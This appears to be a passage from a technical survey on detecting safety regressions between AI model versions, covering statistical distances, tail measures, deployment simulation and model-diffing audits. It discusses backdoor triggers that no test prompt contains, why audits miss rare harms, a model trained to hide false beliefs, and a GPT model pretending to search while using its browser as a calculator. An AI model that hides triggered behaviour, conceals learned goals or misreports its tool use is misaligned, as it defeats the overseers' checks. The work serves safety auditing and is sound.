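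Richter and colleagues note that deception, hallucination and deliberate underperformance are hard to score from a prompt and its response. They suggest that an imperfect score can still reveal a change in such a behavior if it is correlated with it, though the score may also change for unrelated reasons. Their test can take several scores at once, but it does not yet allow a different tolerance for each. Until it does, they suggest running separate tests with a Bonferroni correction, which again reduces statistical power when there are many metrics.

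## Can these distances detect a rise in rare harmful outputs?

An update can make one in a thousand responses harmful and leave the rest unchanged. A busy service would then send out harmful responses every day, yet the distance between the old and new distributions would be close to zero.

### How small the shift is

Let π now stand for the share of responses that turn harmful. As with Anthropic's faulty servers, W1 shrinks in proportion to this share, so on a 0-to-1 score it is at most π. The squared MMD is smaller still:

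MMD²(old, new) = π² × MMD²(replaced, harmful) ≤ 2π²

The "replaced" responses are those that the harmful ones displaced. The limit holds for any kernel with values between 0 and 1, because similarity is then at most 1 within each group and at least 0 across groups.

At π = 0.001, W1 is at most 0.001 and the squared MMD is at most 0.000002. A sample of 1,000 responses will contain no harmful ones 37% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and no calculation on such a sample can reveal the change. Even when a sample includes one or two, sampling noise can hide the change. If harm scores are roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, W1 between two samples of 1,000 from the same version is about 0.006, six times the largest W1 the update could cause.

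### Why counting needs fewer responses

The random error in an estimate of squared MMD shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of responses from each version. The shift in squared MMD is proportional to π², so a general MMD test needs roughly 1/π² responses from each version to detect it. Most of the random error comes from harmless responses, which vary in topic, wording and length.

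A dedicated harm scorer with a pass/fail output discards that variation. Suppose the old version is almost never harmful, and the tester finds five harmful responses, all from the new version. If nothing had changed, each would have been equally likely to come from either version, so the probability that all five came from the new one would be 1/2⁵, or about 0.03. To have an 80% chance of seeing at least five harmful responses, the tester needs an expected count of 6.7, which takes 6.7/π responses.

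| Share that turns harmful | Responses per version, counting | Responses per version, general MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 670 | about 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6,700 | about 1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 67,000 | about 100 million |

The MMD figures are order-of-magnitude estimates and depend on the kernel. MMD on the pass/fail labels would do about as well as counting, since all harmless responses would then have the same label. Averaging a graded score does not solve the problem, because with a standard deviation of 0.1, a test of means needs about 130,000 responses per version to detect a one-in-a-thousand change.

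Counting loses its advantage if harmful responses were already fairly common. Detecting a rise from 1.0% to 1.1% by counting takes about 130,000 responses per version. A scorer that wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses creates the same difficulty, but people can correct its errors by reading the flagged responses, which would include about 67 false alarms in a sample of 6,700.

The tester can also choose prompts that make harm more likely. If the new version answers one in ten dangerous requests harmfully, about 67 such requests are enough to detect the rise by counting harmful responses, and MMD may need only a few hundred responses.

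### Triggers that no prompt contains

Someone can train a model to behave normally until a particular phrase appears in the prompt. If none of the tester's prompts contains the phrase, and the model otherwise answers as before, both versions' responses have exactly the same distribution. Every test, whether it measures a distance or counts harmful responses, will then raise an alarm no more often than its false-alarm rate, however many responses the tester collects.

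Training a trigger into a model may slightly change its token probabilities on ordinary prompts, and a log-probability test might detect that change. But a positive result would show only that the weights had changed, not that a trigger existed or what it did.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

A harmful output can be rare because the prompt is rare, or because the model seldom gives a harmful answer to a prompt known to testers. Angell and colleagues studied the second kind in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They sent 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models, with no attempt to trick them. They took one greedy response, which always uses the most probable token, and then 10,000 samples at temperature 1.

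For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of requests with at least one harmful response rose from 1.6% to 74.0%. Qwen2.5 7B also started at 1.6% but reached 63.9%, a difference between the two models that the greedy test did not show. Olmo 3 7B had the lowest figures, rising from 0.3% to 17.9%.

With 10,000 attempts per request, even a very accurate judge can inflate these numbers. If it wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, each request would have a 63% chance of appearing to get at least one harmful answer. Olmo's 17.9% suggests that the judge makes this mistake less often, at least on Olmo's responses.

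The share of requests that get at least one harmful answer over many tries is also a poor measure for comparing versions. A request with a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting a harmful answer on each try will almost certainly get one within 10,000 tries, and so will a request with a 1 in 10 chance. An update could therefore make harmful answers a hundred times more likely without changing the share. Comparing the probability of a harmful answer on each request avoids this problem, but small probabilities take many samples to estimate.

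### Sampling from an unsafe copy

Importance sampling reduces the cost by drawing responses from a different model that produces harm more often, then correcting for the difference. If p is the model under test and q is the unsafe copy, the estimate from k responses is

P(harm) ≈ (1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where h is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. Suppose the tested model answers a request harmfully once in 10,000 times and the unsafe copy does so half the time. In the simplest case, each harmful response from the copy then counts as 1/5,000. Among 500 responses, about 250 are harmful, and the estimate is 250/5,000/500 = 0.0001. Ordinary sampling would have only a 5% chance of finding even one harmful response in 500.

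Angell and colleagues built the unsafe copies by weakening the internal signal that leads a model to refuse. They kept each copy close to the original, for example by switching back to the original model after the first few tokens. The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer responses.

A tester could estimate the harm probability for both versions this way and compare them, but Angell and colleagues tested separate models, not old and new versions of one. The method requires access to the weights and an unsafe copy that suits both versions. If that copy rarely writes the kind of harmful answer the new version gives, most estimates for that version will be too low, and a regression could look like an improvement.

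Both versions also need to be tested on requests with the same wording. When Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase the requests, the probability of a harmful output often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, paraphrasing raised Phi-4's estimated probability from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand.

A tester without access to the weights can search through prompts instead. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, start with random prompts, keep those that produce the most extreme responses, and search near them for prompts that produce even more extreme ones. If a tenth of the prompts pass each of three successive thresholds, the estimated probability of passing the last is 0.1³, or 0.001. They propose using such estimates to compare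 candidate models. But they measured runaway length and repetition, not harm, and their prompts are strings of tokens unlike those people ordinarily write.

### Measuring the worst 5%

W1 counts all movement in the scores, including improvements, whereas a tail measure uses only the worst scores and shows whether they got better or worse. The 95th percentile, which financial analysts call the value at risk, is the score that 95% of responses do not exceed. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) at the same level is the average score of the worst 5%. *SHARP* (2026), a framework for measuring social harm, computes CVaR over prompts and uses it as the main safety measure for comparing models.

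In the equal-means example, where every old score was 0.20 and 10% of the new ones were 0.92, both tail measures rise from 0.20 to 0.92. If the update were a repair instead, they would fall by the same amount, while W1 would be 0.144 either way. The table also shows rarer severe responses, with the other scores adjusted to keep the mean at 0.20:

| Version | Mean | W1 from old | 95th percentile | Average of worst 5% |
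|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.20 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.20 |
| New, 10% severe | 0.20 | 0.144 | 0.920 | 0.92 |
| New, 1% severe | 0.20 | 0.014 | 0.193 | 0.34 |
| New, 0.1% severe | 0.20 | 0.001 | 0.199 | 0.21 |

When 1% of responses are severe, the 95th percentile falls, so the new version looks slightly safer. The average of the worst 5% (conditional value at risk, or CVaR) still rises because it includes every response beyond that percentile. When only 0.1% are severe, CVaR barely moves, and a sample of 1,000 will often contain no severe responses. On pass/fail scores, if fewer than 5% of responses are harmful, CVaR is 20 times the harmful rate, so it gives no information beyond that rate.

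The average of the worst 5% of scores can't change by more than 20 times W1, so a true W1 of 0.001 limits its rise to 0.02. W1 sets no such limit on the most extreme scores. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) prove in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that two distributions can be arbitrarily close in W1 and Kullback-Leibler divergence and still have very different worst scores in a large enough deployment.

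Some researchers also fit a curve to the highest scores to measure the tail's shape, meaning how quickly scores thin out toward the extreme. This needs far more data. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) compared a small Qwen model with a copy that had noise added to its inputs. With 2,000 prompts, the shape parameter for toxicity appeared to differ by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009. The smaller test had fit the curve to only the top 5% of scores, or 100 responses, and the fit had passed a standard check.

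Tail measures also depend heavily on the scorer. In *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), two variants of one toxicity classifier scored responses from Llama 2 7B, and one variant rated more responses as highly toxic than the other did.

### When most prompts improve and the worst do not

Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, report upper percentiles for real fine-tuned models. Each model answered 700 harmful prompts, and a classifier gave each answer a probability of harm. Before their main experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 4B on 5,000 safe answers:

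| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers above 0.4 | 43.0% | 35.0% |
| Median | 0.365 | 0.296 |
| 90th percentile | 0.707 | 0.738 |
| 95th percentile | 0.824 | 0.867 |
| 99th percentile | 0.938 | 0.961 |

The usual metric improved while the worst answers became slightly worse, much as in the equal-means example. Interpolating between the published percentiles gives a W1 of about 0.05, and over 90% of that comes from scores that fell, so a tester who looked only at the distance would have measured mostly the improvement.

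The evidence is weak because the rise at the 95th percentile is only 0.043 and its standard error is roughly 0.03. In the two other models tested, the same safety training raised the share of flagged answers, so the problem was visible without a tail measure.

Their main contribution is a way to prevent regressions during fine-tuning. For each prompt in a safety set, they take a known safe answer and calculate how much less likely the model has become to give it:

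Δᵢ = log P_old(safe answerᵢ) − log P_new(safe answerᵢ)

A limit on the average Δ would allow the model to get much worse on a few prompts. A chance constraint instead limits the share of prompts where Δ exceeds a threshold. In the main experiments, the threshold was 0.1, meaning the safe answer became about 10% less likely, and the target was to keep the share at or below 5%.

They then fine-tuned the models on ordinary tasks with harmful examples mixed in. On a sentiment task where half the examples were harmful, ordinary fine-tuning raised Qwen 3.5 4B's flagged share from 35.0% to 54.6%, while the constrained version ended at 34.0%. For Qwen 3.5 9B, the constraint kept the flagged share near its starting level of 54.6% on all three tasks, but the 90th percentile rose from 0.78 to between 0.82 and 0.86.

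The same count could serve as a check between versions. It compares them prompt by prompt, using probabilities directly instead of random samples. But it measures only the probability of one particular safe answer. A model that refuses just as often in different words would fail the check, and a model could pass by keeping the old wording likely while also becoming more likely to give a harmful answer. Entesari and Fazlyab used the constraint for training and did not test it as an audit.

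### Forecasting failures beyond the sample

A forecast tries to estimate the worst behavior in a deployment much larger than the test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure the probability p that each prompt produces a harmful output, and convert it to a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

They find that the highest scores rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts, so they fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger numbers of prompts. Along this line, each tenfold increase in prompts divides −log p for the worst prompt by the same factor. For example, if the worst prompt in 100 has p = 0.0001 and the worst in 1,000 has p = 0.01, the factor is 2. The forecast is then p = 0.1 for the worst in 10,000 and about 0.32 for the worst in 100,000.

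Of the misuse forecasts that extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is precise enough to help decide whether a model is safe to release, but errors of that size could easily hide a threefold rise between versions. Using the same prompts for both versions might cancel some of the error.

Schwarzer and Niekum show why we can't count on this. Part of the error depends on the shape of the model's tail, which an update can change. The forecast is also too low when the test set lacks a rare kind of prompt that appears in deployment. On real user prompts marked as toxic, the forecast underestimated the highest probability of starting a response with an offensive word for all eleven models Schwarzer and Niekum tested.

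One proposal is to fine-tune a model to make its worst behavior easier to forecast. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much less likely. But a more accurate forecast does not necessarily mean a safer version. In an earlier run without a safeguard, the forecast also became more accurate, but the highest probability of a leak rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5.

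### Which methods have been tried between versions?

| Method | What the tester needs | Use on old and new versions |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | Model weights and a harm judge | Tested only on separate models |
| Upper percentiles | Graded harm scores | Reported before and after fine-tuning, without a test for chance |
| Share of prompts that worsen | Token probabilities and safe answers | Used to constrain training |
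| Tail forecasts | Harm probability for each prompt | Compared before and after training to improve the forecasts |
| Deployment simulation | Real conversations and graders | Tested on successive releases |

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested deployment simulation, a form of counting, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They had a new model write the next response in real ChatGPT conversations and used another model to count instances of 20 kinds of misbehavior. They then compared these rates with the rates after release, using about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series deployments.

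When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. On the disallowed-content categories, where it could be compared with OpenAI's existing tests, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the existing tests were right 54% of the time. Those tests use prompts that had caused trouble before, which makes harm easier to find, but the result suggests that a change on these prompts does not reliably predict what ordinary users will encounter.

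The simulation performed less well when rates were stable. For GPT-5.4, it predicted rates no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. Its largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while pretending to search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation and the real service.

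OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the method's limit at about one case in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong and then correcting for the imbalance. This would apply importance sampling to prompts instead of responses, but it wouldn't find a failure that depends on a tool or trigger absent from past conversations.

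## Does a large distance mean that the new version is worse?

A harmless change in many answers can increase the distance much more than a dangerous change in a few. Changes in formatting and length have an especially strong effect because they alter many of the tokens in a response, whatever its topic.

### Formatting can outweigh harm

*Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, on 1,000 real user prompts. Markdown tables appeared in 0.7% of the stable release's responses and 13.9% of the newer preview's. The share with formulas in LaTeX, a mathematical notation, rose from 5.2% to 11.1%. Neither change makes a model more dangerous, but both would increase the distance between the two releases' responses.

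The researchers also searched for the tokens where the two releases' next-token probabilities differed most, as measured by Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. They then had each release continue the text 20 times from those points. In one case, the preview always opened a formula with two dollar signs and the stable release with one. In another, the preview used headings where the stable release used bold type. The search found mostly formatting differences like these and did not find any more interesting differences in behavior.

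Another comparison involved a real safety regression. Fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 7B on risky financial advice made it give harmful advice, but also cut its average response from 496 tokens to 68. On 500 new prompts, a judge model found harmful advice in 3.4% of response pairs, always from the fine-tuned version, and a difference in brevity in 82.6%. The Hamming kernel pads the shorter response, so most positions after the 68th would differ. A harmless fine-tune that only shortened the answers could therefore produce nearly the same distance.

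A made-up example shows how little harm can contribute. Suppose an update changes how often a model gives four kinds of response:

| Kind of response | Old version | New version | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 85% | 70% | 0.0225 |
| Answer with a table | 1% | 14% | 0.0169 |
| Refusal | 14% | 13% | 0.0001 |
| Harmful answer | 0% | 3% | 0.0009 |

With a kernel that compares only the kind of response, the squared MMD is the sum of the last column, 0.040. Harmful answers account for 2% of it. A version with no harmful answers, 13% refusals and tables in 20% of its responses would have a larger squared MMD, 0.069, even though it would be safer. Computing W1 on harm scores would remove the effect of tables, but W1 has no sign, so it would not show whether the model had become more harmful or less.

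A tester can check how much formatting and length contribute to the distance by stripping the Markdown, cutting both versions' responses to the same length and computing the distance again. If the new distance is close to the noise floor, formatting and length explain most of the shift. The original distance is still worth keeping, because cutting a response short could remove a harmful ending.

### Do the answers that shift most go wrong?

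If a large shift indicated decline, the new version should fail most often on the prompts where its behavior changed most. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) tested whether such shifts predict negative flips, which are questions that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. They used six pairs of open-weight models, such as Llama 3 and 3.1, and six benchmarks covering multiple-choice questions, mathematics and code. Average accuracy rose in every pair, by 4 to 29 percentage points.

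They measured the shift on each question in several ways:

- KL divergence compares the two versions' next-token probabilities, averaged over a response.
- Likelihood drift is the difference between the average log-probabilities per token that the two versions give to the same response.
- Representation drift is one minus the cosine similarity between the versions' internal vectors for the same text.

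The new version's confidence is a simpler warning sign, so Sheng and Lu tested what each measure added to it. They fitted one model that predicted flips from confidence alone and another that also used the measure, then compared their AUCs on questions not used for fitting. The AUC here is the probability that a flip gets a higher risk score than a question the new version still answers correctly.

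No measure was best on every task. Confidence did best on multiple-choice questions and was usually enough on GSM8K, a set of simpler mathematics problems. On the harder MATH problems, likelihood drift and KL divergence improved the predictions for three of the five main pairs. They helped most often on code, but HumanEval had only 10 to 17 flips per pair. Combinations of measures rarely beat the best single measure.

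This table gives the range of AUCs across the five main pairs when each signal is used alone, where 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| Benchmark | New version's confidence | Likelihood drift |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 0.82–0.85 | not used |
| GPQA (multiple choice) | 0.66–0.75 | not used |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.62–0.78 | 0.51–0.65 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 0.57–0.68 | 0.54–0.62 |
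| HumanEval (code) | 0.61–0.81 | 0.54–0.80 |
| MBPP (code) | 0.62–0.81 | 0.59–0.75 |

These figures cover only questions that the old version answered correctly, which a tester can't identify without an answer key. When all MMLU-Pro questions were included, the AUC of confidence fell to between 0.59 and 0.63, probably because confidence is also low on questions that both versions get wrong. The AUC of likelihood drift sometimes fell less, for example from 0.80 to 0.76 for one pair of versions on HumanEval.

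Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old version. This produced a clear gain, of 1.8 points, in only one of the three examples they discuss, because it also discards correct answers from the new version.

The study measured correctness, not safety. A model can be confident while it helps with a dangerous request, so confidence may be a much worse predictor of harm than of wrong answers. The study also predicted failures question by question, so it doesn't show whether a larger overall distance between two versions means more failures in total. On a related point, Sheng and Lu cite one earlier study that found KL divergence strongly predicts how much a model forgets during fine-tuning, and another that found it an inconsistent predictor.

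### What can a map of models tell us about small updates?

Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026), in *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, collected one response from each of 32 models to each of 10,000 benchmark prompts. They turned every response into an embedding and measured the distance between two models in three ways:

- The first averages the straight-line distances between the two models' embeddings on each prompt.
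- The second compresses those 10,000 distances into a single score, along the direction in which pairs of models vary most.
- The third, the Gromov-Wasserstein discrepancy, compares the pattern of similarities among one model's responses with the pattern among the other's, without matching the prompts. It used 256 prompts to save computation.

The largest distance between successive models in any family was between GPT-2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and GPT-3.5 Turbo was a far better model. The pair with the smallest average distance was GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1 mini, which were released more than two years apart. Qiao and colleagues warn that similar behavior does not imply correct behavior, and that distance alone can't identify which change in data, training or sampling settings caused a difference.

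The ranking of model pairs by distance was fairly stable when the encoder or the distance measure changed. Qiao and colleagues measured agreement with Spearman's ρ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. Three other encoders, one 73 times smaller than the original, gave ρ between 0.92 and 0.93. The compressed score agreed with the average distance at 0.92 and the Gromov-Wasserstein discrepancy at 0.77. An MMD computed from the embeddings of individual tokens agreed at 0.98.

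This is good evidence that the overall ranking of pairs does not depend on one encoder, but weak evidence about small updates. The 32 models form 496 pairs, and most of them are far apart compared with two versions of one model. If two encoders ranked the 50 closest pairs in opposite orders and agreed on all the others, ρ would still be 0.998. A value of 0.93 could occur even if they ranked the closest 162 pairs, about a third of the total, in opposite orders.

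With only one response per prompt, there is no noise floor to compare a small update with. Tests that tell different models apart can also fail to distinguish a model from its successor. For example, Gao and colleagues' character-level MMD test had only 76% power to distinguish Llama 3 8B from Llama 3.1 8B.

### Finding the responses behind an alarm

When the overall distance is an average of per-prompt distances, the tester can sort the prompts by distance and read the responses to those at the top. Some prompts will rank high by chance. Suppose both versions refuse each of 1,000 prompts half the time, and the tester draws ten responses per prompt from each version. The observed refusal rates will still differ by at least 50 percentage points on about 41 prompts. The tester can draw fresh responses to the top prompts to see which differences persist.

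The tester can rank individual responses with MMD's witness function, which is positive for responses more typical of the old version and negative for those more typical of the new. The function can show where two distributions differ even when they have the same mean and variance. Gretton and colleagues illustrate this with a normal and a Laplace distribution. The function is negative in the center and the tails, where the Laplace distribution has more probability, and positive in between.

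*Sample What You Say* (2026) explains that with an exact-match kernel, the witness is the difference between the two versions' probabilities for an outcome. Other kernels smooth this difference across similar responses, so the witness is not an estimate of the difference itself, according to *Two-sample Statistics Based on Anisotropic Kernels* (2017).

In the four-kind example, the witness is −0.13 for answers with tables and −0.03 for harmful answers. If 1,000 responses from the new version were sorted by the witness, with the most typical of that version first, the 140 with tables would come before the 30 harmful ones. Someone who read only the first 100 would see only answers with tables.

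A classifier trained to tell the versions apart ranks the responses differently, because its scores depend on the ratio of the two probabilities. An ideal classifier that saw equal numbers of responses from each version would assign a 93% probability (0.14/0.15) that an answer with a table came from the new version, and 100% for a harmful answer. The harmful answers would therefore come first, although a real classifier might not learn to recognize them from 30 examples. Another precaution is to group similar responses and read a few from every group.

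The strangest responses may not be the ones that cause a large distance. *Localizing Global Discrepancies* (Dorigo, 2026) makes this distinction for particle physics, where researchers look for unexpected events in collider data. It defines an event's contribution as the average change in the distance when that event replaces an ordinary one in a random sample. For MMD with a known reference distribution, ranking events by contribution gives the same order as ranking them by the witness function. An ordinary event can contribute a lot if there are too many like it, while a very strange event may contribute little. Similarly, a standard refusal could explain a large distance if it became much more common, and a single bizarre, dangerous answer could have almost no effect. A safety team should therefore look for strange responses as well as those that contribute most to the distance.

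Two other methods connect the search more closely to a test. *Interpretable Distribution Features with Maximum Testing Power* (2016) selects the points where a comparison would best separate the two distributions. Unlike picking the peaks of the witness function, this accounts for how noisy the difference is. *A Witness Two-Sample Test* (2021) learns a witness function from one part of the data and tests on the rest whether the function's average differs between the two samples, so the same function provides both the ranking and the evidence that the difference is real.

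### Describing the change in words

Reading hundreds of responses is slow, and people may notice only what they expect to find. Kempf and colleagues had a language model list the differences in each pair of responses. They grouped similar differences, summarized each group as a claim such as "the preview uses more tables", and had a judge model check the claims on 500 new prompts. The judge found a difference in table use in 11.4% of pairs, close to the 13.2-percentage-point rise they measured by counting tables directly.

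A sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks another model's internal activity into recognizable features, was about as accurate overall as the language model, but its descriptions were more literal. For example, it reported more pipe and hyphen characters where the language model reported more tables.

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, by Pope and colleagues, adds stricter statistics. In its blinded test, a second language model uses each description to score new responses, and a description passes if its scores separate the versions better than chance. Because the method tests many descriptions, it uses the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which aims to keep the average share of false discoveries among passing descriptions at or below 5%.

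Pope and colleagues ran a trial with a known answer by telling a Gemini model to adopt one of 36 personality traits, such as a particular belief or preference. They repeated the process four times for each trait. In every run, at least one description matched the trait, even though none of the prompts were about it.

They then examined three real changes to models. The results on prompts about personality and values show why size is a poor guide to harm:

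| Change | Descriptions that passed, out of 135 | Average AUC | What the summaries reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training Llama 3.1 8B on another model's reasoning | 108 | 0.74 | Rejected harm more consistently and supported human oversight |
| Editing ten facts in Llama 3 8B | 41 | 0.63 | Drifted to unrelated politics and was more willing to justify harm or deception |
| Making Llama 2 7B forget Harry Potter | 0 | none passed | No confirmed difference |

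The first change was easier to detect but appeared to make the model safer. Editing the facts caused a smaller change that appeared to make the model worse, and a conventional test based on yes-or-no answers showed almost no shift. However, the evidence that the edited model became less ethical is only suggestive, because Pope and colleagues tested the individual descriptions but not the summaries they drew from them.

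A description can also pass when part of it is wrong. The claim "the new version uses more tables and helps with fraud" could pass because the new version uses more tables, even if it doesn't help with fraud. Testing each behavior as a separate claim would prevent this.

Rare changes are harder to find. If harmful advice appears in 3.4% of pairs, about half of the 20-pair batches used to write Pope and colleagues' descriptions will contain no example of it. The method costs about $0.09 per description, so more batches are affordable, but they help only if the prompts can bring out the behavior. The version trained to forget Harry Potter showed no confirmed changes on questions about values, but on prompts about people, professions and other groups, an average of 10 out of 50 descriptions were confirmed.

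Kempf and colleagues had the same problem with a Gemma model trained to assume that its user was a woman, which both of their methods missed. Only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were well suited to revealing the assumption, and on those prompts both versions made it less than 7% of the time. The methods did find that the new version gave shorter answers and sometimes repeated itself. A tester who read that might conclude that the alarm had a harmless explanation and stop looking.

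### Comparing logits on ordinary text

Testers with access to the models' logits, the numbers that become token probabilities, can look for changes that never appear in the sampled responses. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, use the following procedure:

1. Feed both versions the first 30 tokens of 1,000 passages of ordinary web text.
2. At each position, subtract the old version's logits from the new version's and list the 100 tokens that rose most.
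3. Count how often each token appears in these lists, and read the most frequent ones.

One test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI reward models prefer, and then to hide them. One belief was that reward models favor recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense. Without any prompts designed to reveal the beliefs, "chocolate" was among the ten most frequently boosted tokens. The full list contained tokens related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. Changing the text revealed other beliefs. For example, Spanish and multilingual passages led to boosted color words, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish.

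Kocher and colleagues already knew the 52 beliefs when they matched tokens to them. An auditor who saw only the word "chocolate" would have a clue, but would still have to work out what the model had learned and whether it was harmful. The method also needs both versions to use the same tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens. Kocher and colleagues recommend the method as one of the first steps in an audit.

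Other methods compare the models' internal activity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this research, warns that a feature that seems new after fine-tuning may have existed in the old version in a different form. Such findings need further testing, as do explanations written by a language model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) examines a way to turn differences in internal activity directly into words and describes it as promising.

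### From an alarm to a safety test

These methods fit together in an order that starts with cheap, general checks and ends with a direct measurement of harm:

1. Compute the distance and compare it with the tolerance. Repeat the comparison without formatting and at equal length.
2. If there is an alarm, rank the prompts and responses by their contribution. Draw fresh responses to the top prompts, and read examples from every group of similar responses.
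3. Describe each difference as a separate claim, and check it blind on new prompts. If logits are available, use the boosted tokens to suggest further claims.
4. For every confirmed change that could matter for safety, write prompts that give it a chance to cause harm. Count the harmful answers from both versions, using the same judge.

Each step needs fresh data, because responses that suggested a claim will tend to support it.

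Rare harms take far fewer responses to detect with targeted prompts than with ordinary traffic. Suppose an update raises the rate of harmful answers to financial questions from 2% to 15%, and these questions make up 5% of all prompts. If the model never gives harmful answers to anything else, its overall rate rises from 0.1% to 0.75%. A one-sided test at the 5% level needs about 1,200 responses per version to detect the increase with 80% power on ordinary traffic, but only about 60 if every prompt is a financial question.

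A team should run its standard safety tests even when there is no alarm. In the Gemma example, a simple set of questions, such as what to wear to a wedding, would have brought out the behavior that 1,000 general prompts did not.
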